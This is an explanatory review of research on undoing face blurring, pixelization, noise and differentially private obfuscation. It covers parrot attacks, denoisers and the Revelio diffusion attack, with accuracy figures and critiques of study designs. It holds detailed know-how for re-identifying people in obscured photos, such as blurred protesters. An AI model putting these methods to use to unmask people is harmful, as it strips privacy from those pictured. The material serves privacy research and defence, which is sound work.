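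Several of their other results suggest the same thing. The few-shot classifier was far more accurate when they trained it on obfuscated pictures, without a denoiser, than when they trained it on clear ones. Adding the denoiser then improved accuracy on faces by at most about 5% in relative terms, so it helped little once a network had adapted to obfuscated faces. The comparison is only suggestive, because choosing among five people is far easier than choosing among 1,000.

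The noise results also fit. Tripling the noise from σ = 40 to σ = 120 reduced the naive rate only from 8.54% to 5.11%, as if the weakest noise had already been enough to disrupt FaceNet. The denoised rate was much more sensitive, falling from 42.09% at σ = 40 to between 13% and 17% at σ = 80, as expected if it depended on how much identifying information was left in the image.

The pixelization result is harder to interpret. A face made of 6-pixel cells is also unlike anything in FaceNet's training, yet denoising barely helped. The mosaic may have removed too much information, or this denoiser may have been too weak to use what remained. Its window spans about three cells at b = 6 and fewer than two at b = 10, so it had only a few colours to estimate each pixel from.

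Results on handwritten digits show that obfuscated images can still be identifiable when restoration fails. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a model on clear digits and tested it on digits reduced to a mosaic of 4 by 4 cells. It identified 23.5% of them correctly, and 23.43% after an attempt to reverse the mosaic. A model trained on the mosaics themselves identified 83.54%. As with faces, reversing blur helped, raising the clear-trained model's score from 47.8% to 79.82% at the weaker setting. The researchers used a search to try to reverse the obfuscation, not a trained denoiser. Digits are also much easier to identify than faces, because there are only ten possible answers and the images are clean. On photographs of house numbers, the mosaic-trained model scored only 55.07%.

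### What the DP-Pix result can support

Parnami and colleagues concluded that DP-Pix gave consistent protection even with denoising. Part of that protection came from ordinary pixelization. At their settings, the noise is negligible with 10-pixel cells, so the mosaic must account for the low identification rate there. The noise clearly mattered at 2 pixels, where FaceNet identified 53.73% of the faces under a plain mosaic. DP-Pix identification rates were highest at 4 and 6 pixels, where the noise was already weak and the mosaic was not yet very coarse.

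The recogniser in this test was trained only on clear faces. Reilly and Fan had already tried a parrot attack on DP-Pix, training a network on obfuscated faces, in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*. They obfuscated small greyscale photographs of 40 people with 4-pixel cells, trained the network on eight pictures of each person and tested it on two more. It identified the right person 68% of the time at ε = 1 and 83% at ε = 5, on either side of the ε = 3 that Parnami and colleagues used. The rate dropped to 10% only at ε = 0.1, which adds thirty times as much noise as ε = 3.

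A gallery of 40 people is easy, and the rate among 1,000 would probably be below 68%. But a low naive rate on DP-Pix, even one that denoising does not raise, is weak evidence that the pictures are anonymous. Fan co-wrote both studies, and the 2022 experiment would have been more informative if it had included the earlier attack.

### Weaknesses in the design

The lack of a parrot attack is the most serious gap, for blur as much as for DP-Pix. Training FaceNet's classifier on blurred photographs of the same 1,000 people would have shown whether the denoiser did anything beyond correcting the mismatch. A rate near 54% would have meant that it did little else.

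Parnami and colleagues also trained the denoiser on the same type and strength of obfuscation that they used in the test. An attacker who had to guess the strength might do worse. The attacker was weak in other respects, with a small denoiser, a single recogniser and pictures only 84 pixels wide.

At least 150 of the 1,000 people in the re-identification test also had photographs in the denoiser's training set. Parnami and colleagues counted 2,360 people with at least 30 photographs in CelebA and trained on 1,510 of them. The test needed 30 photographs of each person, so it must have drawn on the same 2,360, of whom only 850 were outside the training set. A random draw would give an overlap of about 640 people. This could have inflated the re-identification rates after denoising, though probably not by much. A network with such a narrow window and, if it kept DnCNN's 64 filters per layer,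 only about 225,000 adjustable numbers has little room to memorise faces.

Parnami and colleagues reported no error bars. With 10,000 test pictures, sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, or 1.6 points if each person's ten pictures always succeed or fail together. That is far too small to explain the gains for blur and noise, but it could matter for the small differences in the DP-Pix results, and a second training run might also have produced a somewhat different denoiser.

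Later researchers filled most of these gaps. Todt and colleagues, who first published their comparison later in 2022, used three recognisers, larger faces and denoisers trained on people outside the test. They compared restoration with both the naive and the parrot attack, and found 11 of their 15 methods at least partly reversible. Zhai and colleagues then used much more powerful generative networks against blur that would have left very little facial detail for DnCNN to use.

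## Experiments that compare many obfuscations and attackers

The 2022 experiment had no parrot attack, but *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (Hao, Güera and colleagues, 2020) had already compared naive, parrot and denoise-first attacks on one collection of faces. The parrot attack did best at every strength of blur and pixelization tested. In a larger comparison, Todt and colleagues found that denoising usually did best. The two groups defined the parrot attack differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

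### Eight obfuscations and three kinds of attacker

Hao and colleagues used FaceScrub, which has 106,863 photographs of 530 people, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. They resized the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels and hid the faces in eight ways. Three of these were Gaussian blur, pixelization and median blur, which gives each pixel the middle value of those around it. Three more replaced the face with an average of ten faces or with a synthetic one. The last two, P3 and scrambling, alter the data inside a JPEG file so that only someone with a key should be able to restore the picture.

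The attackers differed in how much they knew about the obfuscation. The naive attacker trained a recogniser only on clear faces. A better-informed attacker also trained it on obfuscated faces, but not on the kind of obfuscation under test. The parrot attacker trained it on faces with the obfuscation under test, at the same strength. In every case the recogniser learned to identify the 530 people from about 120 photographs of each, and then had to name them in other photographs.

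For the denoise-first attack, Hao and colleagues used Pix2Pix, a general method for turning one kind of picture into another by training two networks against each other. The generator turns the obfuscated face into a clear one, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's faces from real photographs. The training penalises the generator for pixel errors and for every face that the discriminator classifies as generated. This makes its output sharper and more realistic than training on squared error alone, which produces an averaged grey. They trained Pix2Pix on three fifths of the people and tested it on others, so it could not have memorised the faces it restored. A recogniser trained on clear faces then identified the restored faces.

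These results are for ResNet50, one of the two recognition networks tested. Size is the width in pixels of the blur kernel or mosaic cell.

| Obfuscation | Size | Naive | Denoise-first | Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| Blur | 5 | 85.3% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| Blur | 15 | 21.9% | 70.7% | 84.7% |
| Blur | 25 | 3.0% | 51.9% | 81.9% |
| Blur | 35 | 0.9% | 36.7% | 79.8% |
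| Pixelization | 5 | 20.8% | 43.9% | 88.4% |
| Pixelization | 15 | 0.3% | 4.3% | 64.3% |
| Pixelization | 25 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| Pixelization | 35 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 32.3% |

The denoise-first column covers only the people whom Pix2Pix had not seen in training, so differences of a few points between columns mean little.

Blurs are easier to compare across studies if σ is expressed as a percentage of the picture's width. The 15-pixel blur has a σ of 2.6 pixels, or 2.0% of the width, which makes it a little weaker than Parnami and colleagues' blur at r = 2 (2.4%). In both experiments, denoising restored the rate to about four fifths of its value on clear faces. The 35-pixel blur has a σ of 4.4% of the width, nearly as strong as the heavy blur in Zhai and colleagues' work (4.9%). Even with the 35-pixel blur, a denoiser from the late 2010s raised the rate from under 1% to 37%.

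Denoising mosaics helped much only when the cells were small, about 26 across the picture. With 15-pixel cells, eight or nine across, the denoise-first attack identified 4.3% of the faces and the parrot attack 64.3%. Those mosaics clearly held information that distinguished the 530 people, but the denoiser failed to put it into a form the recogniser could use. The digit experiments suggested the same.

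The information may not all have come from the face. A mosaic with 35-pixel cells has only nine colours, by Hao and colleagues' count. A recogniser that names a third of the people from nine colours is probably relying on skin tone, hair, lighting or background that several photographs of one person share. (Their text puts the rate for these mosaics above 50%, but their results list 37.3% for one network and 32.3% for the other.)

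Partial knowledge helped the attacker with blur but hardly at all with coarse mosaics. A recogniser trained on clear, median-blurred and pixelized faces identified 57.3% of faces under a 25-pixel Gaussian blur, compared with 3.0% for the naive attack. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between median and Gaussian blur. A recogniser trained on clear, median-blurred and Gaussian-blurred faces identified 0.4% of faces under a 25-pixel mosaic.

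Hao and colleagues also tested verification, which means deciding whether an obfuscated face and a clear one belong to the same person. They measured AUC, the chance that the embeddings of a random matching pair lie closer together than those of a random mismatched pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Under the 35-pixel blur, ResNet50 scored 0.623 with naive training and 0.963 with parrot training, close to its 0.978 on clear faces. Hao and colleagues call verification the more realistic test because the pictured person need not be on any list. But the people in their test pairs also appeared in the training set, so the result does not show that the attack works on people outside it.

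Pixel accuracy was a poor guide to identification. After restoration, the mean squared error was 0.013 for P3 pictures and 0.014 for 15-pixel mosaics, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. But the recogniser identified 33.9% of the P3 faces and 4.3% of the mosaics. When an average or synthetic face had replaced the original, the recogniser identified at most 1.8% of faces after Pix2Pix restoration.

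### Knowing who might be in the picture

An attacker may also have a list of the people who might appear in the images. Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues varied the length of this list in *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, first published in 2019 and extended in 2023.

The 2019 version tested restoration without a list, using 370 celebrity faces that a recogniser could name with confidence when they were clear. Tekli and colleagues hid the faces with 4-pixel mosaics, Gaussian blur, motion blur or random black pixels, then attacked them with five restoration networks. The safest obfuscation depended on the measure. It was motion blur by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, black pixels by the embedding's distance from the clear face, and Gaussian blur by the recogniser's confidence in the right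 name.

This ranking is weak evidence of how the four methods compare in general, because Tekli and colleagues tested each at a single strength, did not match the strengths, and attacked motion blur with a ready-made network but trained the other networks themselves. The change in order after restoration is more informative. Before restoration, the faces with black pixels scored as the best protected on all three measures, but afterwards mosaics and motion blur scored as better protected on structural similarity.

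For the 2023 version they collected 60 photographs of each of 854 celebrities, reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels and blurred them with σ = 5 pixels, or 7.8% of the image width. This blur is much heavier than any Hao and colleagues tried. It leaves about 15% of the contrast in patterns that repeat four times across the picture and almost none in patterns that repeat eight times.

In the denoise-first attack, the attacker trained a deblurring network, and then a recogniser on 45 clear photographs of each person. In the parrot attack, the attacker skipped the deblurring and trained the same kind of recogniser on 55 blurred photographs of each person. Tekli and colleagues counted a person as re-identified if the attack correctly identified them in at least two of five test photographs. The denoise-first attack re-identified 135 of the 854 people (15.8%), and the parrot attack re-identified 692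 (81%).

Counting people this way gives an attack a higher success rate than counting photographs would. If the parrot attack succeeded or failed independently on each photograph, it would need to identify only half of them to reach 81% of people. On the same assumption, the denoise-first attack identified about 15% of photographs. Tekli and colleagues attribute this still-large gap to the recogniser in the denoise-first attack, which was trained on clear photographs but had to identify restored ones.

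With only 100 people on the list, the denoise-first attack re-identified 10 of them and the parrot attack re-identified 81. The parrot attack re-identified the same share of people when the list was more than eight times as long, though a longer list normally makes re-identification harder. Training on more faces presumably made up for the added difficulty.

The attacker also added ten photographs of each listed person to the deblurring network's training set, but this did not make the restored faces any closer to the originals. Tekli and colleagues caution that other networks, or more photographs of each person, might give a different result. Zhai and colleagues' later attack depends on a network that does learn particular people.

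The parrot attack also worked when the attacker didn't know the strength of the blur. In a test with 100 people and seven blur strengths, a recogniser trained on the strongest blur identified between 36% and 46% of the faces on average, depending on whether its training set also included clear faces.

### Fifteen methods and one general attack

Todt and colleagues studied why restoration works on some obfuscations and not on others. They took the 5,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA and used 4,500 for training, 300 for testing and 200 to supply faces for the methods that blend several people. The gallery held about 20 clear photographs of each test subject. The recognisers were FaceNet, ArcFace, VGG-Face2 and an open-source program that compares embeddings with those of their nearest neighbours. A random guess would be right 0.33% of the time.

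| What the obfuscation does | Methods | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles blocks or pixels in a fixed order | Block permutation, pixel relocation | Almost the rate on clear faces |
| Averages neighbouring pixels | Gaussian blur, pixelization | Partly reversed |
| Adds noise, or turns half the pixels grey | Gaussian noise, DP Snow | Partly reversed; DP Snow almost completely |
| Reduces detail under a formal privacy guarantee | DP-Pix, DP Samp | Partly reversed; DP Samp very little |
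| Covers or overlays the face | Eye mask, k-RTIO | Partly reversed |
| Makes small calculated changes to mislead recognisers | Fawkes | Highly reversible |
| Averages the face with nine similar ones | k-Same-Pixel, k-Same-Eigen | At most 15% |
| Replaces the face with a synthetic one | DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN | At most 15% |

The first six rows cover the 11 methods that Todt and colleagues call at least partly reversible. They judge this by the gain over the naive attack, a generous test that includes the eye mask, a black bar across the eyes, even though the naive attack did nearly as well as denoising there.

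They attacked every method with Pix2Pix and with their own denoiser, an autoencoder that they kept simple so that they could tell why it worked. Its first half shrinks the 224-pixel picture to a grid of 56 by 56 points, and its second half enlarges it again. A single linear layer between them connects every point of the grid to every other. The remaining layers, and all of those in Pix2Pix, are convolutional, meaning that they compute each point from the points around it. With just one value at each grid point, the linear layer needs 9.8 million weights, and the total rises with the square of the number of values per point.

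### Undoing and filling in

The linear layer helped separate inversion (undoing the operation) from reconstruction (filling gaps from the prior). Todt and colleagues think these two processes underlie every reversal.

Block permutation tests whether an attacker can reverse an obfuscation when there is no missing detail to guess. It cuts the face into 49 blocks and shuffles them in the same order for every picture, so no detail is lost. A purpose-built attack recovered the order by matching colours in the training pairs, and the recognisers then did as well as on clear faces. The autoencoder came close to that, but Pix2Pix and a version of the autoencoder without the linear layer failed. All of them had the same training pictures, so the networks that failed probably had no effective way to move a block from one side of the face to the other.

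The eye mask tests reconstruction alone, because the bar removes everything under it. The denoiser filled in eyes that fitted the rest of the face, but the recognisers did worse with them than the parrot attack did with the bar left in place. The parrot attack also beat the autoencoder on DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and k-Same-Eigen, which likewise remove most of the face. Todt and colleagues conclude that recognisers perform better with missing detail than with wrong detail. These results partly answer whether invented detail helps identification, since it hurt where a whole region was missing.

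Blur, pixelization and noise lie between these extremes, because each leaves some information that a denoiser can use. Todt and colleagues show the rates for individual methods only in charts, but they describe the order of the results for blur. Their blur has a kernel of 29 and a σ of 2.1% of the face's width, about the same as Hao and colleagues' 15-pixel blur. Standard deblurring methods, including Richardson–Lucy deconvolution from the 1970s, achieved higher rates than the naive and parrot attacks. Pix2Pix and the autoencoder, which had trained only on faces, did better still, but neither reached the rate on clear faces.

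Pixelization to 16 cells across was also partly reversible, and the autoencoder again did worse without its linear layer. To undo pixelization, a network seems to need information from distant parts of the face, which Parnami and colleagues' denoiser could not use because of its 17-pixel window.

That may also explain a disagreement over DP-Pix. Todt and colleagues used 12-pixel cells, about 19 across the face, and settings that give a noise scale of 5.7 grey levels. Parnami and colleagues' version with 4-pixel cells was nearly the same, with 21 cells across and a noise scale of 5.3. Denoising made little difference in Parnami and colleagues' 2022 experiment, but Todt and colleagues found DP-Pix partly reversible. Todt and colleagues' faces were larger and their denoisers could use the whole picture, so a weak attack probably explains part of the earlier result.

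Gaussian noise with σ = 200 was also partly reversible. Averaging over patches of skin explains this better than Todt and colleagues' explanation that noise leaves some pixels unchanged. That is true of DP Snow, which they set to replace half the pixels, but Gaussian noise with σ = 200 alters practically every pixel.

### Why the comparisons disagree about the parrot attack

Denoising beat the parrot attack on most obfuscation methods in Todt and colleagues' test, but did much worse than it in the tests by Hao and colleagues and by Tekli and colleagues. The results differ because the groups trained the recogniser differently. Todt and colleagues' parrot attack puts obfuscated photographs in the gallery but uses a recogniser trained on clear faces, which produces poor embeddings for both the gallery and the test picture. The other two groups retrained the recogniser on obfuscated photographs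 of the people it had to name.

Denoising is the better choice for an attacker with a ready-made recogniser and some clear photographs of each candidate, but an attacker who can train a network on dozens of photographs of each candidate does better without it.

Real attacks could succeed more or less often than Todt and colleagues' rates suggest. They deliberately used a simple network and trained it to match the structure of the picture rather than to preserve identity, and they expect a more advanced one to do better. But their test may also have been easier than a real attack, because they used high-quality pictures, took the largest face in each, and ran a closed-set test with only 300 people. In a smaller test, recognisers given restored faces did slightly better than people looking at the obfuscated ones, and the more natural-looking obfuscations were not consistently easier to reverse.

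### When the training pictures do not match

A denoiser may be used on faces that differ from those it was trained on. To test the effect of this, Todt and colleagues trained theirs on DigiFace-1M, a collection of computer-generated faces of people who do not exist, and tested it on CelebA. It still worked well for most obfuscations, so training such a denoiser doesn't require photographs of real people.

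A mismatch in the obfuscation mattered more. They trained denoisers on blurs with kernels of 21, 25, 29, 33 and 37 pixels and tested each on faces blurred with a kernel of 29. The matching denoiser did best, and the re-identification rate fell as the kernels moved apart. This is because a denoiser learns to approximately invert the blur it was trained on, so it corrects a different blur by the wrong amount. For example, if a face has the 29-pixel blur, an exact inverse of the 37-pixel blur would give a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels about 2.7 times its proper contrast. An inverse of the 21-pixel blur would give it less than half.

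Denoisers trained on noise, DP Snow or pixelization did much worse on blurred faces, as Todt and colleagues had expected. The attacker in their study avoids this problem by applying the same obfuscation to other photographs and training on those. An attacker who has only the published picture can usually tell which kind of obfuscation was used but has to guess its strength, and the denoiser works better the closer that guess is.

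### Reversal tests in 2026

Newer methods of hiding faces mostly use neural networks, as do the newest tests of reversal. In *GAN-Invert*, Kashyap and Ali (2026) attacked ten learned methods, including ones that make makeup-like changes, separate identity from other features, or use encryption that only a key should reverse. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network (the same family as Pix2Pix) to turn protected pictures back into the originals, and it did so with high accuracy. They attribute the weakness to bounded distortion, meaning that these methods change the picture only slightly to keep it useful for other tasks.

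That argument applies to a light blur, which also leaves most of the picture in place, but not to a heavy blur or a coarse mosaic, which remove most of the fine detail. Kashyap and Ali recommend basing protection on information theory or cryptography instead.

Other evaluations still don't try to reverse the obfuscation. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve methods, none of them blur, pixelization or plain random noise, on 99,928 pictures of 2,069 people. For each method, the researchers measured how many altered faces three current recognisers, working together, no longer matched to the original. They set the threshold so that the recognisers would wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Three methods hid between 93% and 96% of faces, and no other hid more than 27%.

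Wei and colleagues used a naive attack, giving the recognisers the altered faces as they were. The attack was also unusually easy in one respect, because it compared each altered face with the photograph it came from, while a real attacker would normally have a different photograph. Two of the three successful methods, TI-DIM and TIP-IM, make small calculated changes to mislead recognisers. Fawkes works in a similar way, and Todt and colleagues found it highly reversible, so a denoiser might also undo much of the protection that TI-DIM and TIP-IM give. The third method, CIAGAN, replaces the face altogether, and in Todt and colleagues' test the recognisers identified no more than 15% of its faces after denoising.

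## Diffusion models against heavy blur

In the earlier comparisons, denoisers failed to make most heavily blurred faces identifiable, but Zhai and colleagues identified 95.9% of faces blurred to a similar degree.

Revelio had two advantages over the earlier attacks. Its denoiser is a diffusion model, a type of network that builds a picture gradually out of random noise, and it had trained on other photographs of the people whose faces it later restored. It is hard to tell how much each advantage contributed, and the answer matters to anyone whose photographs an attacker doesn't have.

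### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, researchers damage clear photographs with noise and teach the network to estimate the damage. They mix a clear photograph y with noise as follows:

y_t = √γ_t · y + √(1 − γ_t) · ε

Here ε is an image of pure random noise, and γ_t sets how much of the photograph remains at step t. The mixture looks almost clean when γ_t is near 1 and is almost entirely noise when γ_t is near 0. This noise is part of the method and is separate from any noise added to obfuscate the photograph.

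The network then estimates the noise in the mixture. Zhai and colleagues' training objective, which training makes as small as possible, is

E ‖f_θ(x, y_t, γ_t) − ε‖²

- f_θ is the network, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers.
- x is the blurred photograph.
- y_t is the noisy mixture, and γ_t tells the network how noisy it is.
- ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences between the estimated noise and the true noise ε over all pixels.
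- E averages the result over many pairs of blurred and clear photographs, noise levels and random draws of noise.

An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the face, because the mixing formula can be solved for y. Suppose pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, a pixel has the value 0.4, and the noise there is 1. At γ_t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.866 × 1 = 1.066. If the network estimates the noise as 1, solving for y gives exactly 0.4, and if it estimates 0.9, the result is 0.57. At γ_t = 0.01 the same error of 0.1 would shift the pixel by about 1, half the distance from black to white.

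A single estimate from very noisy input is therefore unreliable, so the model works in many small steps. It starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and estimates again. Each estimate is an average of the faces that could fit, as with any network trained on squared error, and the early averages are blurry. Once chance has made a pixel look more like eyebrow than skin, the next estimate averages mostly over faces with an eyebrow there, and later steps reinforce that choice. The result is one sharp face drawn from the plausible ones, and a second run with different noise gives a different face.

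Zhai and colleagues feed the blurred photograph x to the network alongside the noisy mixture, so every estimate depends on it. Without x, the network would learn only what faces look like in general, and its output would be a random person. The light and shade that survive in x show roughly where the jaw and eye sockets are, and using them makes the network's noise estimates more accurate. This steers the result towards the pictured person, but it does not guarantee that blurring the restored face again would reproduce x.

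### The test on 6,084 people

Zhai and colleagues took their photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits. They used 28,000 photographs of 6,084 people as both the diffusion model's training set and the gallery. The test set contained 97 other photographs of 50 of these people. Each was 256 pixels wide and had either the light blur (K = 37) or the heavy blur (K = 81). A random guess would be right less than 0.02% of the time.

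The Revelio paper compares its method with a naive attack, a parrot attack that retrains ArcFace on blurred faces, and four existing restoration methods. It also measures identity distance, the angle between the ArcFace embeddings of the restored face and the original photograph.

| What the recogniser received | Correct at K = 37 | Correct at K = 81 | Identity distance at K = 37 | Identity distance at K = 81 |
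|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces (naive attack) | 38.1% | 0.0% | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Blurred faces (parrot attack) | 60.8% | 51.5% | – | – |
| Todt and colleagues' denoiser, retrained | 35.0% | 8.0% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| GFP-GAN | 26.8% | 1.0% | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| DifFace | 37.1% | 1.0% | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| PULSE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| Revelio | 100% | 95.9% | 0.37 | 0.71 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the two parrot figures. The order in its table, given here, is the more plausible, since heavy blur should be harder.)

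Zhai and colleagues give no unit for identity distance, but the values fit radians, in which unrelated faces are about 1.57 (a right angle) apart. In the tests for *IConFace*, the average similarity between two clear photographs of the same person was equivalent to a distance of about 0.81 radians in one collection and 0.91 in another.

The heavy blur leaves little more than the broadest patterns of light and shade, but in this test those were usually enough to tell people apart. Revelio correctly identified 93 of the 97 faces. In the other four cases, the recogniser generally chose someone who looked much like the person in the picture.

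Denoising also beat the parrot attack by a wide margin, the reverse of what Hao and colleagues found. Their parrot attack learned from about 120 photographs of each person, while CelebA-HQ has about five per person. Revelio also had many attempts at each face, while the parrot attack had only one.

The 95.9% was measured under favourable conditions, even apart from the small number of test images. The version published in 2026 has the same main results as the 2025 preprint, but adds that the 50 people had 12 to 24 gallery photographs each, 19 on average. The average for the whole gallery is below five, so a simple random draw is very unlikely to have produced this group. Zhai and colleagues found that with three to five photographs per person, faces were restored just as well but re-identified less accurately, though they do not say by how much.

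They also divided the photographs between gallery and test set at random. CelebA-HQ often includes pictures of a person from different years, with different hair or accessories, but a random split can put one picture in the gallery and another from the same evening in the test set. The matching make-up, hair and lighting would then have made re-identification easier.

The published version adds a harder test on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of lower-resolution photographs with less consistent poses. After further training on 13,083 LFW photographs, Revelio identified 70.6% of 150 front-facing test pictures under the heavy blur. The identity distance was 0.69, about the same as on CelebA-HQ, but the recogniser matched a smaller share of the faces to the right person. Zhai and colleagues suggest noisier gallery photographs and slightly less faithful restoration as possible reasons.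 The nearly equal distances point mainly to the gallery, because by that measure the faces were restored about as accurately on both datasets.

### Why other restorers produce the wrong person

GFP-GAN, DifFace and PULSE were built to repair old, small or badly compressed photographs. GFP-GAN uses features from the damaged picture to steer a network that generates realistic faces of people who don't exist. DifFace uses the damaged picture to estimate a partly noisy version of the clear face, then a diffusion model trained on faces in general removes the noise. The damaged picture doesn't directly influence those later steps, whereas in Revelio it influences every step. PULSE searches a face generator's outputs for a face that would match a given small picture when shrunk.

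All three rely on a prior about faces in general. Many faces are consistent with a heavily blurred image, and such a prior favours a realistic one, whether or not it is the right person's. According to *Optimizing ID Consistency in Multimodal Large Models* (2026), methods like DifFace struggle with severely degraded faces because they emphasise restoring existing detail over generating missing detail.

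More realistic restorations are not necessarily easier to identify. Zhai and colleagues measured realism with FID, which compares the overall statistics of restored pictures with those of real photographs; a lower score means more realistic pictures. Under the heavy blur, DifFace scored 99.9 and Todt and colleagues' simple denoiser scored 134.6. But the simple denoiser's faces were closer to the right person (a distance of 1.16 against 1.26), and the recogniser identified 8% of them, against 1% of DifFace's. The comparison is not quite fair, because Zhai and colleagues report retraining only the simple denoiser for these blurs. Even so, the result fits the theory that sharpening a picture by guessing the missing detail reduces accuracy.

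Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect deliberately in *Bridging Information Asymmetry*. When they fine-tuned a diffusion-based restorer with a reward for good-looking pictures, its image quality score rose, but the angle between the embeddings of the restored and true faces grew from 54 to 74 degrees (0.94 to 1.29 radians). That is about as far off as GFP-GAN was under Zhai and colleagues' heavy blur. Adding a reward for matching the true face's embedding reduced the angle to 47 degrees and raised the quality score further.

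An invented face can even get a higher automatic quality score than the real one. In Yao and colleagues' main comparison, on 3,000 celebrity portraits, GFP-GAN's restorations scored 75.4 on a common measure of image quality, compared with 72.8 for the original photographs. The restored faces were on average 58 degrees from the originals.

Part of Revelio's lead might come from training on exactly the blur used in the test, whereas GFP-GAN and DifFace learned from mixtures of accidental damage that were mostly milder than K = 81. Nobody has reported how GFP-GAN or DifFace would perform after the same training. Their results on the light blur, which is closer to what they were built for, give some idea. They reduced the identity distance from 1.32 to about 0.9, but the recogniser still identified no more of the faces they restored than of the blurred ones.

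Todt and colleagues' retrained denoiser also did no better than the naive attack, although they had found a clear gain with nearly the same blur. The recogniser in this test worked unusually well on lightly blurred faces, which left the denoiser less to correct, and it had to choose among 6,084 people instead of 300.

### Memory as a source of identity

Earlier research had found that diffusion models sometimes partly reproduce their training images. Zhai and colleagues built their attack on this tendency, which developers usually consider a flaw. A model trained on other photographs of the target may generate that person's real features, even ones that the blur erased.

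The model does not do this reliably. Zhai and colleagues restored the same heavily blurred picture many times and found that some results closely resembled the target while others looked like someone else. They attribute this to the memory affecting only some runs. Averaging the results would obscure the good ones, so Revelio finds the gallery photograph nearest to each restored face and chooses the most frequent name.

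Such a vote can be right even if most of the restorations are wrong. If 30% of the restored faces match the right person and no one else gets more than 10%, the right person still wins. The vote fails when most of the restorations match a lookalike.

After matching the face to a name, Revelio can also improve the picture by training the model further on the named person's gallery photographs. Under the heavy blur, this reduced the identity distance from 0.71 to 0.64 and corrected details around the eyes and mouth. It doesn't affect the 95.9% result, because it happens after the naming. The final picture also can't be used to confirm the name, because if the name is wrong, the extra training makes the face look more like the wrong person.

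Zhai and colleagues did not measure how much the memory contributes. That would require a second diffusion model trained without the 50 test people, with their photographs kept in the gallery. This setup would match an attacker who downloads a ready-made deblurring model and collects photographs of a few suspects. Zhai and colleagues' closest experiment used people who were new to the system.

### People missing from the gallery

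This open-set test used 97 heavily blurred pictures of 91 people who had no photographs in the gallery or the training data. Of the pictures, 57 came from CelebA-HQ and 40 from another collection. The aim was to learn whether Revelio could detect that these people were absent, and whether it could restore their faces anyway.

Revelio classifies a person as absent from the gallery if none of the restored faces is close enough to any gallery photograph. It correctly classified 92% of the absent people, but it also wrongly classified 12% of the pictures from the earlier test as showing absent people, for an overall accuracy of 90%. Zhai and colleagues appear to have chosen the cut-off using these same pictures, in which case Revelio would probably do a little worse on new ones.

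Half of the pictures in this test showed people in the gallery, but in a crowd the proportion is usually far lower. If ten of 1,000 blurred protesters were in the gallery, Revelio at this setting would correctly name at most nine of them and wrongly name about 79 of the other 990. A larger gallery would contain more lookalikes, which Zhai and colleagues identify as the main cause of these false matches.

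The restored faces were surprisingly close to the originals. Their average identity distance was 0.86 for people Revelio recognised as absent from the gallery, compared with 0.71 for people in it. The blurred faces of people in the gallery started at 1.50. Measured from that starting point, the improvement for strangers was about four fifths of the improvement for people the model knew. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the blurred picture and a general knowledge of faces, and less from memory of particular people. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the model partly learned to reverse the blur and partly borrowed features from similar faces in its training data.

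The few strangers whom Revelio mistook for people in the gallery had a smaller average distance, 0.78. This may be chance, since there were only about eight such pictures. But if resembling someone in the training data helps the model restore a person's face, it also makes that person more likely to be misidentified.

A distance of 0.86 is about what separates two clear photographs of the same person. But each restored face is compared with its own original, which has the same pose and lighting. An attacker would have a different photograph of the person, and the distance to it would usually be larger.

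The open-set test measured only recovery, not whether the people could be identified. It did not include rerunning the recogniser with their other photographs in the gallery, or showing the restored faces to friends or relatives. Under light blur, DifFace faces at a distance of 0.88 led the recogniser to the right person 37% of the time, and GFP-GAN faces at 0.90 did so 27% of the time. As a rough guess, an attacker with a good gallery but a diffusion model that had never trained on the target might do about as well from a single restoration under heavy blur. Repeated attempts could raise that rate. Even a rate of a third would be far above the naive attack's 0%, though far below 95.9%.

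### Unknown and stronger blur

In the main test the attacker knew the exact strength of the blur, which someone with only the published picture would not. Zhai and colleagues found that this makes little difference. They trained a network to estimate the kernel size K from the blurred picture alone, and its average error was 0.93 over odd sizes from 1 to 81. Around K = 81, that is an error of about 1% in σ.

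The estimate still worked when σ was not the usual value for the kernel size K. For a picture blurred with K = 27 and σ = 6, the network estimated a kernel size of 39, which normally goes with σ = 6.2. The network had learned to measure how blurred the picture was, so the kernel size hardly mattered. A model trained on K = 37 and σ = 5.9 then restored the face well.

The restoration tolerated larger errors than this. A model trained on K = 81 still gave good results when the true kernel was up to 6 larger or smaller, which corresponds to a σ between 11.6 and 13.4 pixels instead of 12.5. This test restored 50 pictures once each and measured how close the results were to the originals, not re-identification rates. Todt and colleagues measured those rates with mismatched blurs and found that they fell steadily, though their kernels differed by up to 8 around a size of 29, a much larger relative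 error.

This tolerance applies to Gaussian blur of roughly the right strength. Adding another kind of damage to the blurred images, such as JPEG compression, disrupted Revelio until Zhai and colleagues trained it on that damage too.

Zhai and colleagues did not train a model for any blur stronger than K = 81, but they expect that more training could overcome a stronger blur as long as the blurred picture still carries some information about the original. That condition is too weak, because the remaining information has to distinguish the person from others. As blur gets stronger, rounding eventually gives different faces the same blurred values, and then no amount of training can help. K = 81 evidently does not reach that point for most people in a gallery of 6,084, and nobody has shown how strong a blur would.

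### Restorers built to keep the identity

Developers of ordinary photo restoration tools have started to treat it as a defect when a restored face looks like a different person. Yao and colleagues' final system lowered the average angle between the restored and true faces to 51.5 degrees, compared with 58 for GFP-GAN and 63 for DifFace on the same pictures. These figures are not comparable with Zhai and colleagues' results for heavy blur, because the pictures had a random mixture of blur, shrinking, noise and compression.

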